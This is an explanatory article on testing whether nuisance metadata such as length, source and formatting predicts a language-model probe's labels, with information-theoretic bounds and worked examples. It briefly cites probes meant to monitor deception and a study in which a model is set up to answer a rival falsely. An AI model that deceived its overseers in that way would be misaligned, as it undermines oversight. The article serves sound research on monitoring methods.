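# Predicting Probe Labels from Nuisance Metadata with Flexible Classifiers

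## Probes, nuisance metadata and the metadata-only test

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of an example from a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes at each layer while processing text. Researchers train probes to find out what a model represents, such as whether a statement is true or whether a piece of code will pass its tests, and some propose using them to monitor for deception. They usually judge a probe by its accuracy on examples outside its training data. That accuracy is weak evidence about what the model represents if a trivial feature of the examples predicts the labels equally well. For example, the true statements in a dataset may be longer than the false ones or come from a different website, and a probe can then score highly by detecting length or source.

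The metadata-only test checks how well nuisance metadata predicts a probe's labels. An analyst trains a flexible classifier to predict the labels from facts about each example, such as its length and source, without using the activations or the text. The better the classifier performs, the weaker a high probe score is as evidence that the probe detects the intended property.

### Why high accuracy does not identify what a probe reads

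To build a probe, a researcher runs labelled examples through a model with fixed weights, records the activations at a chosen layer and token, and trains a classifier on them. The classifier is usually linear, meaning that it computes a weighted sum of the activations. A good score shows little more than that the activations contain information that predicts the label. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders on a task in which every main verb was in the past tense, so that tense could not help. Probes still recovered the tense of new sentences about 80% of the time, against 50% for guessing, which shows that the encoders carried information they did not need for the task.

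When data are confounded, it is unclear whether the probe has found the intended property at all. Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 statements, half of them true. Five hundred come from an encyclopaedia, and 450 of those are true. The other 500 are plausible trivia invented by a language model, and 50 of those happen to be true. A probe trained on these statements reaches 90% accuracy, but so does a rule that calls every encyclopaedia statement true and every invented one false. The probe may have found truth, the difference in style between the two sources, or some mixture, and its accuracy is consistent with all three. A probe with 96% accuracy could not be relying on source alone, but most of its success could still come from source.

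*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies the extreme case, where two candidate properties agree on every training example. A model learns a secret bit from its prompt and should report it honestly to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same label, so a "truth probe" and a "prescribed-answer probe" fitted to those trials are the same probe. In one experiment, two probes both classified held-out ally trials perfectly, and nothing in the ally data could have distinguished them. On the same rival trials, however, one scored an AUC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. AUC, also written AUROC, is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, and chance is 0.5.

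A nuisance variable is any recorded or computed feature of an example other than the property the probe is meant to read. It becomes a confound when it is associated with the label in the dataset, as source is in the example above. If each source had supplied equal shares of true and false statements, source would still be a nuisance variable, but it alone would not help a probe predict the label.

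### Five kinds of nuisance variable

Length is the easiest metadata to record, and it can predict the label better than chance. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, probed a model on 444 programming tasks to predict whether the code it was about to write would pass. The number of prompt tokens alone gave an AUC of 0.657, against 0.881 for the probe. *RAGTruth* (2024) is a corpus of nearly 18,000 model-written responses in which annotators marked unsupported passages ("hallucinations"). Longer responses contain more hallucinations, as expected, because each extra sentence is another chance for error. The strength of the link depends heavily on the task. On the RAGTruth test data, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, measured an AUC of 0.712 for length alone in question answering but only 0.515, close to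 chance, in summarisation.

Source covers the dataset, website or institution an example came from, and often its topic too. Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues (2026), in *CG-Probes*, built probes to grade the medical risk of search queries from cancer patients. They point out that a probe can trivially separate queries about liver metastases from queries about parking, whatever it is supposed to grade. For two measures of urgency, they mostly compared queries on the same topic, and topic then explained 12% and 22% of the variance in the probe's scores. For a third measure, the sensitivity of the subject, they had no same-topic pairs, and topic explained 81% of the variance. Some of this is inevitable because sensitivity depends on the subject, but the team concluded that this probe had mainly learned to separate clinical from administrative queries. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic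 Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) addresses source in the design of its antibiotic resistance probe, pairing each positive stretch of DNA with a negative one from the same assembled genome and within 20% of its length.

Position can mean the place of an example in a document or sequence. If a model's chains of reasoning tend to fail late, guessing a fixed fraction of the way through the chain will often land near the failing step. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) uses such a guess as a baseline. Position can also mean the token at which the researcher reads the activations. If the encyclopaedia statements all end in a full stop and some of the invented ones break off mid-sentence, a probe on the last token reads punctuation for every encyclopaedia statement but an ordinary word for some of the invented ones.

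Formatting includes bullet points, capital letters, answer options and prompt templates. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) concerns probes meant to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. When the experimenters rewrote ordinary prompts in a benchmark layout, such as multiple choice, a standard probe classified 94.5% of them as tests.

Generation metadata records which model wrote a text, under what prompt, and at what sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random the model's word choices are). Models differ greatly in how often they make things up. In the question-answering part of the RAGTruth corpus, Shen (2026), in *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, counted hallucinations in 4.4% of GPT-4's responses and 51.2% of Llama-2-7B's. A detector that only recognised GPT-4's style would therefore rank responses fairly well.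 Rathmayr and colleagues saw this effect in their results. Their best detector, a probe combined with a text classifier, scored 0.924 with all six writing models pooled and 0.896 on average within a single writing model.

Metadata tables don't capture every confound. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examines whether truth probes track the probability the model assigns to a statement, and builds a dataset in which the false answers are the probable ones. Finding that length, source and other metadata don't predict the labels would not have revealed this confound.

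### Logistic regression and boosted trees

Logistic regression is the simpler of the two classifiers that the test uses. It predicts the probability *p* of a positive label from variables *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on by

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Each variable changes the log-odds at a constant rate. The analyst has to convert categories such as source into columns of zeros and ones, and fill in missing values.

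Gradient-boosted trees add up many small decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no splits, such as "longer than 12 words" and then "from the encyclopaedia", with a number at the end of each path. Boosting starts from the overall share of positives. It computes the error on every training example (the label, 0 or 1, minus the predicted probability), fits a small tree to those errors, and adds a fraction of the tree's output to the running prediction:

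*F*ₘ(*x*) = *F*ₘ₋₁(*x*) + *η* *h*ₘ(*x*)

Here *F* is the predicted log-odds, *h*ₘ is the new tree and *η* is a small step size such as 0.1. The procedure then repeats on the remaining errors, often a few hundred times.

Trees suit metadata because they handle messy data well. Suppose the true statements run from 8 to 15 words and the false ones are either shorter or longer. A logistic regression on length would have almost no slope, but a tree can isolate the 8-to-15-word range with two splits. A variable's units do not affect the splits, since only the order of its values matters. Many implementations also split categories directly and send missing values down whichever branch lowers the error. In the running example, only the invented statements have a sampling temperature, so a missing value there identifies a statement as coming from the encyclopaedia. Trees can also use combinations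 of variables that an additive model cannot represent.

A flexible classifier does not always score higher than a linear one, so it is worth running both. When Di Cicco predicted code correctness from prompt length alone, logistic regression scored 0.657 and gradient boosting 0.649. With one numeric variable and a few hundred examples, there was probably no extra pattern for the trees to find, and they fitted a little noise.

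### Where the test comes from

The idea has a clear precedent in brain imaging, where classifiers are trained to predict what a person sees or does from a scan. In *The Same Analysis Approach*, Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017) recommended running the same analysis on the variables of the experimental design, on control measurements such as reaction times, and on simulated data with no effect in it. If a classifier can make the prediction from trial order alone, trial order could explain its success on the scans.

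### The test, step by step

1. List the variables. Some are already on record, such as source, writing model, prompt template, temperature and place in the file. Others take a line of code. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) computes character length, word count, digits, commas, capitalised words and whether a question ends in a question mark, while *Represented but misread* (2026), on whether models represent who wrote a text, uses 14 surface statistics. The full wording stays out, because words can carry the intended property itself. A classifier on words is still a good separate check. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) reports that one reached an AUC of 0.84 on the unfiltered HaluBench dataset from the answers alone, although the task was to judge whether a document supports the answer.

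2. Drop every variable computed from the label. In the RAGTruth corpus a response usually counts as hallucinated if annotators marked at least one passage, so the number of marked passages is the label under another name. Notes that annotators add while labelling deserve the same suspicion. Leaving such a column in produces a near-perfect score that says nothing about the dataset.

3. Make grouped splits, which keep related examples on the same side of the division between training and test data. If someone made a false statement by editing a true one, the two belong together. The RAGTruth corpus has six responses to each prompt, one per writing model, so a random split puts most test prompts in the training data as well. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 datasets for probing grammar and found how bad repetition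 can get: memorising the training items was enough to label 98% of the test items in one part-of-speech dataset. Grouping has a trap of its own, which Görgen and colleagues demonstrate with four scanning runs. Condition A comes before B in two runs and after it in the other two, and the measurements depend only on order. Hold out one run, and two of the three remaining runs have the opposite order, so the classifier learns the wrong association and gets 0% right. Holding out one run of each order restores 50%. A metadata-only score far below chance is therefore a warning about the design, and the analyst should not read it as a clean result.

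4. Fit three classifiers on the same training data: a majority-class baseline that always predicts the commoner label, a logistic regression and boosted trees. The majority baseline matters when labels are unbalanced. With 34.9% of responses hallucinated, as in the RAGTruth test data, always answering "supported" is right 65.1% of the time.

5. Tune inside the training folds. Boosted trees need a depth, a step size and a number of trees, and choosing these by test score inflates the result. Di Cicco made 50 random divisions into 80% training and 20% test data, chose all settings by five-fold cross-validation within the training part (fitting on four fifths, scoring on the last fifth, in rotation), and used each test part once. The inner folds need the same grouping as the outer split.

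6. Report AUC, accuracy and log loss on the held-out examples, with intervals. Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label, and in base 2 it leads to an estimate of information in bits. In the running example the source variable alone gives an accuracy of 90%, an AUC of 0.90 (counting ties as half) and a log loss of 0.47 bits, against 1 bit for a coin-flip forecast. For the intervals, the analyst should resample whole groups. Chachamovits (2026), in *Two tests of phase-structure features for transition prediction*, has four versions of each prompt and resamples all four together, 10,000 times. An interval computed over repeated splits of the same few hundred examples, like Di Cicco's ±0.014 for the length baseline, says little about how the score would move with new examples.

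7. Repeat everything with shuffled labels. The score should fall to chance, as it did for the probes of Řeháček and colleagues. If it stays above chance over many shuffles, the pipeline has an error, such as settings chosen on the test data. The way of shuffling matters. *Represented but misread* shuffles labels within source groups, which preserves each group's share of positives. Do that to the 1,000 statements, with the encyclopaedia and the trivia generator as the groups, and the source rule still gets 90%. The analyst then learns whether anything beyond source predicts the label, but needs a shuffle across the whole dataset to check the pipeline.

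8. Remove the variables group by group and refit: first without length, then with length back and source out, and so on. A large drop identifies a confound worth fixing. A small drop is harder to interpret, because nuisance variables stand in for one another. If encyclopaedia statements are also longer, dropping source may cost almost nothing. Fitting each group on its own as well catches this.

The probe should run on the same splits as the metadata-only classifier so that their scores are comparable. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* sets a sensible minimum standard for this comparison. A probe counts as evidence about the model's internal information only if it beats both the majority class and a classifier trained on prompt features, and the reported result is the gap between the probe and the stronger of these two baselines.

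Probing software now includes parts of this test. The *Baseline* page for lmprobe, a Python package for probing, lists baselines that use the majority class, sentence length, word counts and shuffled labels. A single command runs and ranks a whole set of them. The baselines take only the prompts and their labels, so the user cannot enter source or sampling temperature. The default classifier is logistic regression. If the user supplies no test prompts, the command scores the baselines on their own training data, which inflates their scores. An analyst still has to build the metadata table by hand to run the full test.

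## Turning prediction scores into bits of label information

Information theory can be used to measure, in bits, how much the metadata reduce uncertainty about a probe's labels. This measure distinguishes cases that can have the same accuracy. For example, a metadata-only classifier that is right 80% of the time may have found a moderate tendency across the whole dataset, or a rule that determines most of the labels and doesn't help predict the rest. An analyst can also measure in bits how much information a model's activations add to the metadata.

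### Entropy and mutual information

Let *Y* be the label and *N* the nuisance variables. Entropy measures the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the metadata:

*H*(*Y*) = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*)

Here *p*(*y*) is the share of examples with label *y*. A balanced binary label has an entropy of 1 bit. An unbalanced one has lower entropy, because always guessing the more common label is right more than half the time. In the RAGTruth test data, where 34.9% of the responses count as hallucinated, the entropy is 0.933 bits.

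Conditional entropy, *H*(*Y*|*N*), is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the metadata. To compute it, take the entropy of the label within each combination of metadata values, then average, weighting each combination by how often it occurs. Mutual information is the difference between the two entropies:

*I*(*Y*;*N*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y*|*N*)

The mutual information between the metadata and the label is zero when they are independent, and it equals *H*(*Y*) when the metadata determine the label. Among the 1,000 statements in the running example, where source predicts 90% of the labels, the label entropy within each source is 0.47 bits. Knowing the source therefore removes 0.53 bits of the original 1 bit of uncertainty.

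### Why log loss gives a lower bound

With real data, nobody can compute *H*(*Y*|*N*) directly. It depends on the true probability of each label given the metadata, *p*(*y*|*n*), and a dataset may contain only one example of most metadata combinations. The metadata-only classifier supplies an estimate of that probability, *q*(*y*|*n*). Its expected log loss is the average of −log₂ *q*(*Y*|*N*) over new examples from the same population. Multiplying and dividing by *p* inside the logarithm splits this loss into two parts:

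E[−log₂ *q*(*Y*|*N*)] = E[−log₂ *p*(*Y*|*N*)] + E[log₂ (*p*(*Y*|*N*) / *q*(*Y*|*N*))]

The first part is *H*(*Y*|*N*). The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss the classifier incurs because its probabilities differ from the true ones. This divergence is never negative, so the expected log loss is at least as large as *H*(*Y*|*N*), and therefore

*I*(*Y*;*N*) ≥ *H*(*Y*) − expected log loss

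Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, derived this bound for probes, with activations in place of metadata. The gap between the two sides comes entirely from the classifier's error, so a weak classifier understates the information. They concluded that researchers should use the best-performing probe they can find, however complex, because it gives the tightest estimate. That advice is contentious for probes, since a complex probe may compute something that the language model does not. It is hard to fault for metadata, because the analyst wants to know how much label information the metadata contains. The analyst should therefore use whichever of logistic regression and boosted trees has the lower log loss on validation data.

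Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, rearranged the same identity:

expected log loss = *H*(*Y*) − *I*(*Y*;*N*) + divergence

A high log loss can thus come from uninformative metadata or a poor classifier, and it is impossible to tell which from the loss alone, so an estimate of 0.02 bits does not prove that a dataset is clean.

The formula must use the entropy of the actual labels. An analyst who assumed 1 bit for the RAGTruth labels would credit 0.067 bits to a classifier that had learned only the share of hallucinated responses. Qin, Kim and Gedeon (2021), in *Neural Network Classifier as Mutual Information Evaluator*, tested classifier-based estimates on five overlapping clusters of synthetic points, for which they could calculate the true information. When the labels were equally common, the estimates fell 1.5% to 4% below the truth,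 as a lower bound should. When some labels were more common than others, an ordinary classifier gave estimates 7% and 9% too high on the two simplest versions of the data, probably because the calculation still assumed five equally common labels.

### Two datasets with an accuracy of 0.80

Two constructed datasets show how much accuracy can hide. Both have balanced labels, and in both the only metadata variable is source.

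In the *uniform dataset*, half the examples come from a source where 80% of the labels are positive and half from a source where 20% are. The best rule predicts the commoner label for each source and is right 80% of the time. Every example is equally predictable, and the remaining uncertainty is

−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.722 bits

The source therefore carries 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits.

In the *split dataset*, 30% of the examples come from a source that is always positive, 30% from one that is always negative, and 40% from a mixed source where positive and negative labels are equally likely. The best rule correctly labels all the examples from the first two sources and half of those from the mixed source, so its accuracy is again 80%. Knowing the source leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about each mixed example and none about the others. That averages 0.4 bits per example, so the source provides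 0.6 bits of information about the label.

| | Uniform dataset | Split dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Examples whose label the source fixes | 0% | 60% |
| Best accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Best AUC | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Conditional entropy | 0.722 bits | 0.400 bits |
| Mutual information | 0.278 bits | 0.600 bits |

In the split dataset, the source provides more information about the label overall but none on the mixed examples, so an analyst can use those examples to measure a probe's accuracy without this confound. The uniform dataset has no such subset, so the analyst would have to rebalance it or collect new examples.

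### What accuracy alone implies

These two datasets are the extremes of the possible range. With balanced labels and a best possible error rate of 0.2, metadata carries between 0.278 and 0.6 bits of label information.

The reason lies in the shape of the binary entropy function, *H*₂(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*). For each combination of metadata values, let *e* be the probability of the rarer label, which is also the error rate of the best guess there. As *e* goes from 0 to 0.5, *H*₂(*e*) rises from 0 to 1 along a curve that bends downwards. The curve never falls below the straight line 2*e*, so the average entropy is at least twice the average error. The bend also means that, for a fixed average error, entropy is highest when every combination has the same error rate. Hence, when the overall error *e* is the lowest possible,

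*H*(*Y*) − *H*₂(*e*) ≤ *I*(*Y*;*N*) ≤ *H*(*Y*) − 2*e*

The uniform dataset is exactly at the lower limit because its error rate is 0.2 everywhere. The split dataset is at the upper limit because its error rate is always either 0 or 0.5.

The lower limit follows from Fano's inequality. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) includes this version for balanced binary labels. The upper limit is usually named after Hellman and Raviv, who published it in 1970, but Hu and Xing (2012), in *Analytical Bounds between Entropy and Error Probability in Binary Classifications*, trace it to a 1965 work by Kovalevskij.

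Only Fano's limit holds for every fitted classifier. Suppose the metadata determine every label through a complicated pattern, and boosted trees learn enough of it to reach 80% accuracy. The metadata then carry 1 bit, well above the maximum of 0.6 bits that the other limit would give. Fano's limit still holds because the classifier computes its predictions from the metadata, so the predictions cannot contain more information about the label than the metadata do. Hu and Xing confirm that Fano's limit applies to any type of classifier, while a non-optimal classifier's error can exceed the other limit. If a published paper reports only "80% accuracy on balanced labels", a reader can therefore infer that the metadata carry at least 0.278 bits, but cannot infer a maximum below 1 bit (leaving sampling error aside).

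The midpoint of the two limits can be a poor estimate of the label information. For the constructed datasets it is 0.439 bits, which is wrong for both. Gupta, Wever and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Information Leakage Detection through Approximate Bayes-optimal Prediction*, studied this estimate while measuring how much a computer system's observable behaviour reveals about a secret. The midpoint overstates the information when labels are unbalanced. Suppose 30% of the labels are positive and the metadata are irrelevant. Always predicting a negative label gives an error of 0.3, so the limits are 0 and 0.281 bits and the midpoint is 0.14 bits, although the true value is zero. The paper's alternative estimate uses predicted probabilities.

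Probabilities also preserve information that yes-or-no predictions discard. In the split dataset, a classifier that assigns probabilities of 1, 0 and 0.5 to the three sources keeps all 0.6 bits. If it must answer yes or no and guesses at random on the mixed source, its answers carry 0.278 bits. If it always answers yes on that source, its answers carry 0.396 bits, which by Hu and Xing's exact formula is the most that yes-or-no answers can carry at this error rate.

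### Overconfidence and recalibration

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 70% of the examples it assigns a probability of 0.7 are positive. Calibration has little effect on accuracy but a large effect on log loss.

Suppose a classifier picks the better label for every example in the uniform dataset and so is right 80% of the time, but always gives that label a probability of 0.99. Each correct prediction costs −log₂ 0.99 = 0.0145 bits, and each wrong one costs −log₂ 0.01 = 6.64 bits. The log loss is

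0.8 × 0.0145 + 0.2 × 6.64 = 1.34 bits

and the estimated information is 1 − 1.34 = −0.34 bits. True information cannot be negative, so the bound is still correct, but it is useless. The divergence term accounts for the whole gap of 0.62 bits between −0.34 and the true 0.278. An analyst who read the negative estimate as "no confound" would approve a dataset whose source predicts 80% of the labels.

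The lower bound requires log loss computed on the true labels, but some formulas for log loss leave them out. The one that Gupta and colleagues print averages the entropy of the classifier's predicted probabilities. This makes no difference on average if the classifier is perfectly calibrated, but the overconfident classifier has a predicted entropy of only 0.08 bits, so the estimate becomes 0.92 bits, more than three times the true value.

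Recalibration corrects the probabilities without retraining the classifier. The analyst sets aside a calibration set from the training data, keeping related examples together as in the main split, and fits the classifier on the rest. The analyst then compares the classifier's probabilities with the actual frequencies in the calibration set and fits a function that maps the probabilities to the frequencies. In the example, predictions made with probability 0.99 are right 80% of the time, so the function maps 0.99 to 0.80. Applying the function to the test set lowers the log loss to 0.722 bits and brings the estimate back to 0.278. The calibration examples must be new to the classifier, because boosted trees may well be right 99% of the time on the examples they were fitted to, and the function would then leave 0.99 unchanged.

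Several methods can convert the classifier's scores into calibrated probabilities. Platt scaling fits a logistic regression with the score as its only input. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a constant. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, which makes it more flexible but more likely to overfit a small calibration set. It can also return a probability of exactly 0 or 1, and if such a prediction is wrong for even one test example, the log loss is infinite. Limiting all probabilities to a range such as 0.001 to 0.999 prevents this.

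Evidence is mixed on which calibration method works best for tabular data. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for predicting which telephone customers will leave, found that isotonic regression worked best for four of five models, while temperature scaling failed on tree ensembles trained with class weights. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) reports that Platt scaling and isotonic regression can make strong tabular models worse, and that beta calibration and Venn–Abers prediction helped more consistently.

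Gupta and colleagues compared information estimates directly, on synthetic data where the true values were known. For one classifier, isotonic regression had an average error of only 0.3% of the label entropy on balanced data without label noise. At a noise level of 50%, its error rose to 21%, compared with about 7% for Platt scaling. For another classifier, recalibration sometimes made data with no label information appear to have some. It is therefore sensible to compare the raw and recalibrated versions by log loss on validation data and choose one before using the test set.

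Recalibration cannot add distinctions that a classifier never made. Suppose the overconfident classifier runs on the split dataset, guessing at random on the mixed source and assigning 0.99 to its chosen label every time. Its log loss is again 1.34 bits. Recalibration removes 0.62 bits and leaves 0.722, which is still above the true conditional entropy of 0.4. The classifier gave the same score to examples whose labels the features determine and to examples whose labels are coin flips, so no function of that score can separate them. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) calls the removable part calibration error and the remainder refinement error. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) divides the remainder into information lost between the features and the score (here 0.322 bits), which only a better classifier can recover, and uncertainty that the features cannot remove (here 0.4 bits).

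### Small samples

The lower bound holds for the expected log loss, but an analyst can only measure the average loss on a finite test set. If that average is too low by chance, the estimate can exceed the true information.

On the uniform dataset, a calibrated classifier has a loss of 0.32 bits on each correct prediction and 2.32 bits on each wrong one. With 200 independent test examples, the average loss has a standard error of 0.057 bits, so a 95% interval around the estimate of 0.278 bits runs from about 0.17 to 0.39. With 10,000 examples, it narrows to between 0.26 and 0.29. An analyst claiming a minimum amount of label information in the metadata should quote the lower end of the interval. When examples are related and resampled as whole groups, the interval will usually be wider.

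A small training set, by contrast, lowers the estimate on average, because the classifier learns less of the pattern and its predictions diverge further from the true probabilities. Fitting the classifier on a quarter, a half and all of the training data can reveal this. If the estimate is still rising with all the data, the metadata probably carry more information about the label than the estimate indicates.

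Counting labels in a table, without held-out data, overestimates how much information the metadata carries about the labels. If 500 examples with random labels are spread evenly over 100 combinations of source and length, each combination has five examples. By chance, some combinations will have five identical labels, and many will have a four-to-one split. Calculating the entropy from these counts gives about 0.17 bits of apparent information on average, although the true amount is zero. With only one example per combination, the metadata would appear to determine every label.

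General guarantees are too loose to help here. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) bounds the difference between estimated and true values by two terms. One grows with the flexibility of the classifier, and the other with the most extreme probability it may assign. With 1,000 examples, probabilities limited to between 0.01 and 0.99, and 90% confidence, the second term alone is about 1.03 bits, which is more than a binary label can carry. Resampling gives a more useful interval, though with a weaker theoretical guarantee.

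A more fundamental difficulty is that large amounts of information are hard to certify from a limited sample. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2020) consider any method that produces a lower bound with 99% confidence and assumes nothing about the distribution. They prove that, with *n* ≥ 50 examples, the bound will be no larger than 2 ln *n* + 5 nats at least 96% of the time (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The proof uses the fact that when a variable has vastly more possible values than the sample has examples, nearly every value in the sample is unique. The sample then looks the same as one from a distribution with only a few multiples of *n*² possible values. A method that must be right for both distributions cannot certify more information than the distribution with fewer possible values has.

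This limit hardly matters for probe labels, though it is a serious obstacle to showing that two images share hundreds of bits. A balanced binary label carries at most 1 bit, while the limit is about 27 bits for 1,000 examples and more than 18 bits even for 50. The practical difficulties are a noisy test average and a classifier that misses part of the pattern.

### Information that a given classifier can use

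Mutual information counts everything that an ideal predictor could extract. Xu and colleagues illustrate the drawback with an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with an opponent's plans as the decrypted text does, because unlimited computation could break the code. Only the decrypted text is useful to someone with limited computation.

They therefore define information relative to a family *V* of allowed predictors, such as all logistic regressions. The conditional *V*-entropy is the lowest expected log loss that any member of the family can achieve:

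*H*ᵥ(*Y*|*N*) = inf over *f* in *V* of E[−log₂ *f*(*Y*|*N*)]

Usable information is the resulting improvement over having no input:

*I*ᵥ(*N*→*Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y*|*N*)

The family must include predictors that ignore their input, so that usable information is never negative. If the family contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. *Data Checklist* (2024) uses usable information, and a conditional version of it, to build "unit tests" for datasets that closely resemble the metadata-only test.

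The choice of classifier family can completely change the estimate. When true statements have 8 to 15 words and false ones are shorter or longer, length carries the full 1 bit of information about a balanced label. Small decision trees can use all of it, but a logistic regression can use almost none. A metadata-only score therefore applies to a particular family, and a linear model's failure to predict the label from length doesn't show that length carries no information. Testing variables one at a time can also miss information, because some predict the label only in combination.

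Computation can increase usable information even though it cannot increase mutual information. If someone adds a column that records whether a statement has between 8 and 15 words, logistic regression can use the full bit. A language model's layers may also make information more usable as they process a text, which complicates any comparison between activations and metadata.

### Conditional gain

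A metadata-only estimate shows how much the metadata reveal about the label. Researchers usually also want to know whether the activations, *A*, reveal anything more. Conditional mutual information is the formal version of that question:

*I*(*Y*;*A*|*N*) = *H*(*Y*|*N*) − *H*(*Y*|*N*,*A*)

The added information is the uncertainty about the label that the activations remove for someone who already knows the metadata. If a probe on the 1,000 statements detects only their source, it adds 0 bits. A probe that predicts truth perfectly adds 0.47 bits, which is all the uncertainty that remains once the source is known.

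Scoring activations and metadata separately and then subtracting can give a badly misleading estimate of what the activations add. Suppose that, in the split dataset, the activations reveal the label of every mixed example and carry no information about the labels of the rest. The activations alone provide 0.4 bits and allow 70% accuracy, while the source alone provides 0.6 bits and allows 80%. Subtracting gives −0.2 bits, but a classifier with both inputs gets every label right, so the activations add 0.4 bits to the source.

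Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed a direct way to measure this addition. They train one classifier on a baseline *B* joined to the activations, and another on the same baseline joined to a vector of zeros. The result is the difference in performance:

Perf([*B*; *A*]) − Perf([*B*; 0])

The zeros only keep the two inputs the same size, and training the second classifier on the baseline alone works just as well. When performance is negative log loss, the difference estimates conditional usable information:

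*I*ᵥ(*A*→*Y*|*B*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*|*B*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y*|*B*,*A*)

They applied the method to parts of speech, such as noun and verb. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so the baseline was the model's embedding of the word itself, before any processing of its context. For ELMo, an early language model with two contextual layers, subtraction gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20 bits, which halved the apparent loss between layers. In the twelve-layer model RoBERTa, subtraction suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the model mostly loses information the word alone already reveals, and that information from context remains available much deeper in the network.

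One of their smaller results indicates the size of the measurement error. For sentence sentiment, ELMo's first layer scored 0.18 bits under subtraction and 0.17 under conditional probing. The true score cannot be lower under conditional probing, because the best classifier with both inputs is at least as good as the best one with activations alone. Differences of about 0.01 bits in such experiments are therefore probably noise.

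For the metadata test, the nuisance variables take the place of the word embedding. The conditional gain is the improvement in prediction when activations, or a probe's score, join a classifier that already has the nuisance variables. In bits, it is

log loss with *N* − log loss with *N* and *A*

For instance, if prompt length already predicts whether code will pass its tests, the gain measures what the activations add to length. Activations often have thousands of dimensions and can swamp a dozen metadata columns, so it is often more practical to add only the probe's score. The probe must then score each training example without having been fitted to it, for example through cross-validation. Otherwise its training scores overstate its accuracy, and the combined classifier relies on them too much.

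The metadata-only estimate is a lower bound, but a conditional gain can be too high or too low because it is the difference between two log losses. Pimentel and colleagues show that its error is the difference between two divergences. A poor metadata-only classifier inflates the gain, while a poor combined classifier lowers it and can even make it negative. For example, if the metadata-only classifier's loss is 0.05 bits too high and the combined classifier's is 0.15 bits too high, the estimated gain is 0.10 bits too low.

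That inflation is the more worrying error because it can make a confounded probe look sound. For the statements of 8 to 15 words, a logistic regression on length has a metadata-only loss near 1 bit. If some direction in the activations happens to distinguish medium-length texts, adding the activations to the regression produces a gain of nearly 1 bit, even though the probe uses only information about length. If both classifiers used boosted trees, the metadata alone would predict the label and the gain would vanish. Conditional gain is therefore reliable only when the metadata-only classifier is about as good as the analyst can make it.

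The size of a gain also depends on how much uncertainty was left to remove. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated studies, a task that requires inferring how much the studies' true effects differ. Probes then predicted a quantity that depends on this hidden variation. When the test data shifted so that sampling noise dominated, the conditional gain in *R*², the share of the target's variance that the predictions explain, fell from 0.58 to 0.31. Headroom, Garg's term for the gap between what simple inputs could predict and what the full input allowed, also shrank, from 0.62 to 0.33. The activations supplied about 95% of the headroom in both cases, so the smaller gain is not good evidence of a damaged representation.

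The same adjustment works for binary labels. If the text of each example fully determines its label, the headroom is the conditional entropy of the label given the metadata. A gain of 0.3 bits is then 42% of the headroom in the uniform dataset and 75% in the split dataset. If annotators have mislabelled some examples, no classifier can remove all of that uncertainty, so these percentages will be too low.

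## Labels that only a combination of variables predicts

Analysts often screen nuisance variables one at a time, for example by comparing the average length of the true and false statements, then the share of true statements from each source. A dataset can pass all of these checks and still have labels that the metadata predict well, because two variables together can carry information that neither carries alone. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003) note in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* that, in prediction generally, a variable that is useless by itself can be useful together with others. An interaction confound is a combination of nuisance variables that predicts the label better than the sum of their separate effects does.

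Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 statements from two sources. The compilers of source A made their false statements by adding an invented detail to true ones, so the false ones tend to be longer. The compilers of source B cut qualifications out of true statements to make false ones, so there the false ones tend to be shorter. The researcher divides the statements into short and long and finds 250 in each cell:

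| | Source A | Source B | Both sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 225 of 250 true (90%) | 25 of 250 true (10%) | 250 of 500 true (50%) |
| Long | 25 of 250 true (10%) | 225 of 250 true (90%) | 250 of 500 true (50%) |
| Both lengths | 250 of 500 true (50%) | 250 of 500 true (50%) | 500 of 1,000 true (50%) |

The labels follow a noisy exclusive-or, meaning that a statement is usually true when it is either short or from source B, but not both.

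### Zero bits alone, 0.531 bits together

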